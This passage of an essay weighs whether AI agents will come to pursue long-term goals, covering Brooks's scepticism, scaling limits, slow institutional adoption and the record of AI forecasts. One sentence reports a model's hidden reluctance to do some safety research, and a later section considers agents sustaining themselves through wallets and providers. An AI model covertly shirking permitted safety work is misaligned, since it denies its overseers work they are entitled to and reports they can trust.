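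Brooks argued that these warnings confused real advances in one part of AI with the far larger job of building a machine with a will of its own. Deep learning had taught machines to tell whether a picture showed a cat, but not that a cat is more like a dog than like a salamander, and it did nothing to give them intent or any overarching goal. Faster computers would not supply these things. Brooks wrote that, with spectacular luck, thirty years of work might produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

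Brooks was one of the seventeen members of the AI100 panel that started work the following year. The panel's sentence about "long-term goals and intent" pairs the same two ideas, but the panel wrote the report jointly, so Brooks may not have written it.

The essay rests on two premises. The first, that AI was progressing only in narrow skills, now looks wrong. Any leading language model can explain how cats, dogs and salamanders are related, and can use that information in a task it has never seen. The second is that intent is separate from skill and does not emerge as skill grows. Recent evidence mostly supports this. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index, yet it made no sales in Andon Labs' business trial. The main counterevidence is GPT-6 Astra's hidden reluctance to do some safety research, which may be only a learned aversion.

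The usual answer to Brooks is that long-term behaviour matters whether or not there is intent behind it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a version of this answer the same month in a comment for the website Edge, writing that the concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions. If an agent told to expand a chain of shops spends two years buying up the leases on a street, the other shopkeepers have to leave whether or not the agent wanted anything.

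This answer works if "intent" means an inner experience of wanting. It is less complete if the word refers to how the system produces its behaviour, because that affects what the system will do next. If someone deletes the agent's notes, an agent that merely follows them will stop buying, while one with a standing aim of its own would look for another way to get the leases. A sceptic who relies on the distinction therefore needs to name a behaviour that intent would produce and skill alone would not. Forming new aims unasked is a good candidate, and agents still do little of it.

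Brooks's lizard finds its own food and warmth and keeps itself alive between tasks, which no AI agent has managed outside a simulation. The lizard cannot plan a year ahead or negotiate with a wholesaler. Machines have not acquired abilities in the same order as animals did, although measuring AI against lizards, and later against mice or people, assumes that they will. The absence of a lizard's abilities is therefore poor evidence that more advanced ones are centuries away.

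### Limits on data, computing and money

Even if a machine could in principle have long-term goals, developers might run short of what they need to build one. The third AI100 panel, twelve experts led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University, raised this possibility in *AI Goes Mainstream*, its report of 10 November 2026. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel credits the chief advances in generative AI since 2021 to scaling, or building systems with ever more data and computing power, and finds that scaling is now running into limits on both.

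New high-quality data is becoming scarce, and computing for the largest models costs too much, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The study's panel expects developers to rely more on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. It also says that "AI is not yet paying its way". Spending on data centres and chips has surpassed earlier investment booms, but the benefits do not show up in economic statistics or in companies' returns. If investors lost patience, funding for bigger models could run out before new data does.

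Scaling was always going to become more expensive. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, L, falls with the amount of computing in its training, C, approximately as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Increasing computing power tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Cutting it by another 11% requires another tenfold increase. If a developer's computing power grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by a slightly smaller amount each year.

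On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its models predicted unseen OpenAI code after pretraining alone. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR analysed OpenAI's figures and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

More computing is very unlikely to explain the whole change. If OpenAI's computing had been growing fivefold a year, it would now have to grow about 5⁷-fold, or 78,000-fold, a year to fit the formula. Better methods or better data must account for most of the change. This is a reason not to infer a slowdown from the constraints the AI100 panel found, but it does not contradict the panel's finding, since the panel expected smarter algorithms to take over.

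One company's results on one kind of text, over less than a year, are still a narrow basis for a forecast. If the test includes AI-written code, that code may also be unusually easy for AI to predict. As Sutton's objection to pretraining implies, getting better at predicting text does not give a model aims. The analysis mainly shows that general ability was still improving in 2026.

Wooldridge's panel ended by concluding that few people foresaw the pace of progress over the previous five years, and that if that pace continues, the next five should be just as surprising.

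### Institutions that change slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, expect slow change even if models keep improving quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, which can go only as fast as people and organisations change.

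Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They also expect people to stay in charge, since a business has little use for a system it can't rely on, and they expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

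Some later evidence fits this view. Epoch AI notes that models matched human experts on OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from tasks in real occupations, soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained small. Agents have also run real shops, but with people correcting their mistakes and rebuilding their software.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified and partly qualified their position. In a guide to the essay that September, they explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. That November they published a joint statement with people who wrote *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built strong artificial general intelligence, a system that can do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if developed and deployed soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when it will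 come. In November 2026, Kapoor said of METR's judgment tasks that it was no surprise to see models fall short on open-ended work.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that agents with long-term goals will soon be widespread, but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone will build one, since that takes only one willing company. Andon Labs has already given agents shops, budgets and bank accounts. AI companies are also the quickest to adopt their own products, so hospitals and banks can delay adopting them without slowing AI research much.

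Institutions matter most for upkeep. The law does not allow an AI system to own anything, so any bank account or lease it relies on belongs to a person or company that can close or cancel it. An agent could hold the password to a cryptocurrency wallet and pay some bills from it, but it would still need a computing provider willing to serve it. If companies and governments chose to, they could for a long time keep agents from supporting themselves, however capable the agents were.

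### The record of forecasts

Forecasts of autonomous machines have been too optimistic since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The first AI100 panel, though cautious about long-term goals, wrote in 2016 that "autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace". Ten years later, driverless taxis serve only a limited number of cities. If most past forecasts of autonomy were too early, current ones probably are too.

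But the opposite error is just as common. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on several tests, including a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

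Forecasts of METR's time horizons have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 already allowed for faster progress, but its March replacement was more than four times as high.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
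| Simon, 1965: machines do any human work by 1985 | Still not true in 2026 | Far too early |
| AI100 panel, 2016: autonomous transport "soon" common | Limited to some cities in 2026 | Too early |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Too late |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 (experts: 8.6%) | Gold-medal scores in July 2025 | Too late |
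| Arguments Greenblatt took seriously: 8-hour horizon by August 2025 | 2.3 hours then; past 8 hours by February 2026 | Early by about half a year |
| Cotra, January 2026: 24 hours by the end of the year | About 40 hours by November | Too late |
| Cotra, March 2026: over 100 hours by the end of the year | About 40 hours by November | Probably too early |

These cases are a selection, so counting them proves little. But the forecasts that were far too early were about machines acting in the open world, while those that were too late were all about tasks with checkable answers. *AI 2027* fits the pattern. Naam finds that the task lengths in the original scenario, at 80% success, are 111 times OpenAI's horizon for its own internal work and 114 times Google's, although this compares a forecast about well-defined programming tasks with messier work. The record therefore supports caution about how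 soon agents will look after themselves in the world, and much less caution about long projects with a clear test of success.

The Forecasting Research Institute returned to the subject in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). In April and May it asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates are about twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's forecast for a comparable milestone.

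The panel answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the mathematical results of that autumn, and long-range forecasts like these can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Superforecasters had also badly underestimated AI in the institute's earlier tournament. However, the word "every" makes this a demanding milestone, because one occupation that is hard to automate can delay it for years, and many such occupations depend on kinds of judgment that models still do badly at.

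Whichever date is right, the milestone measures professional skill rather than the ability to sustain a long-term goal. A shopkeeper who has kept a business alive for thirty years has pursued such a goal without ranking near the top tenth of lawyers, accountants or graphic designers. An AI system might likewise pursue one long before 2047, or outperform people in every profession without ever doing so.

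On 1 January 2018, Brooks predicted that an AI system with an ongoing existence, for which no day simply repeats another, would not reach the level of a mouse before 2030. An always-on agent with good notes already has some continuity from one day to the next. Whether it has reached the level of a mouse depends on which abilities are compared, and as of late 2026 a mouse is still much better at finding food.
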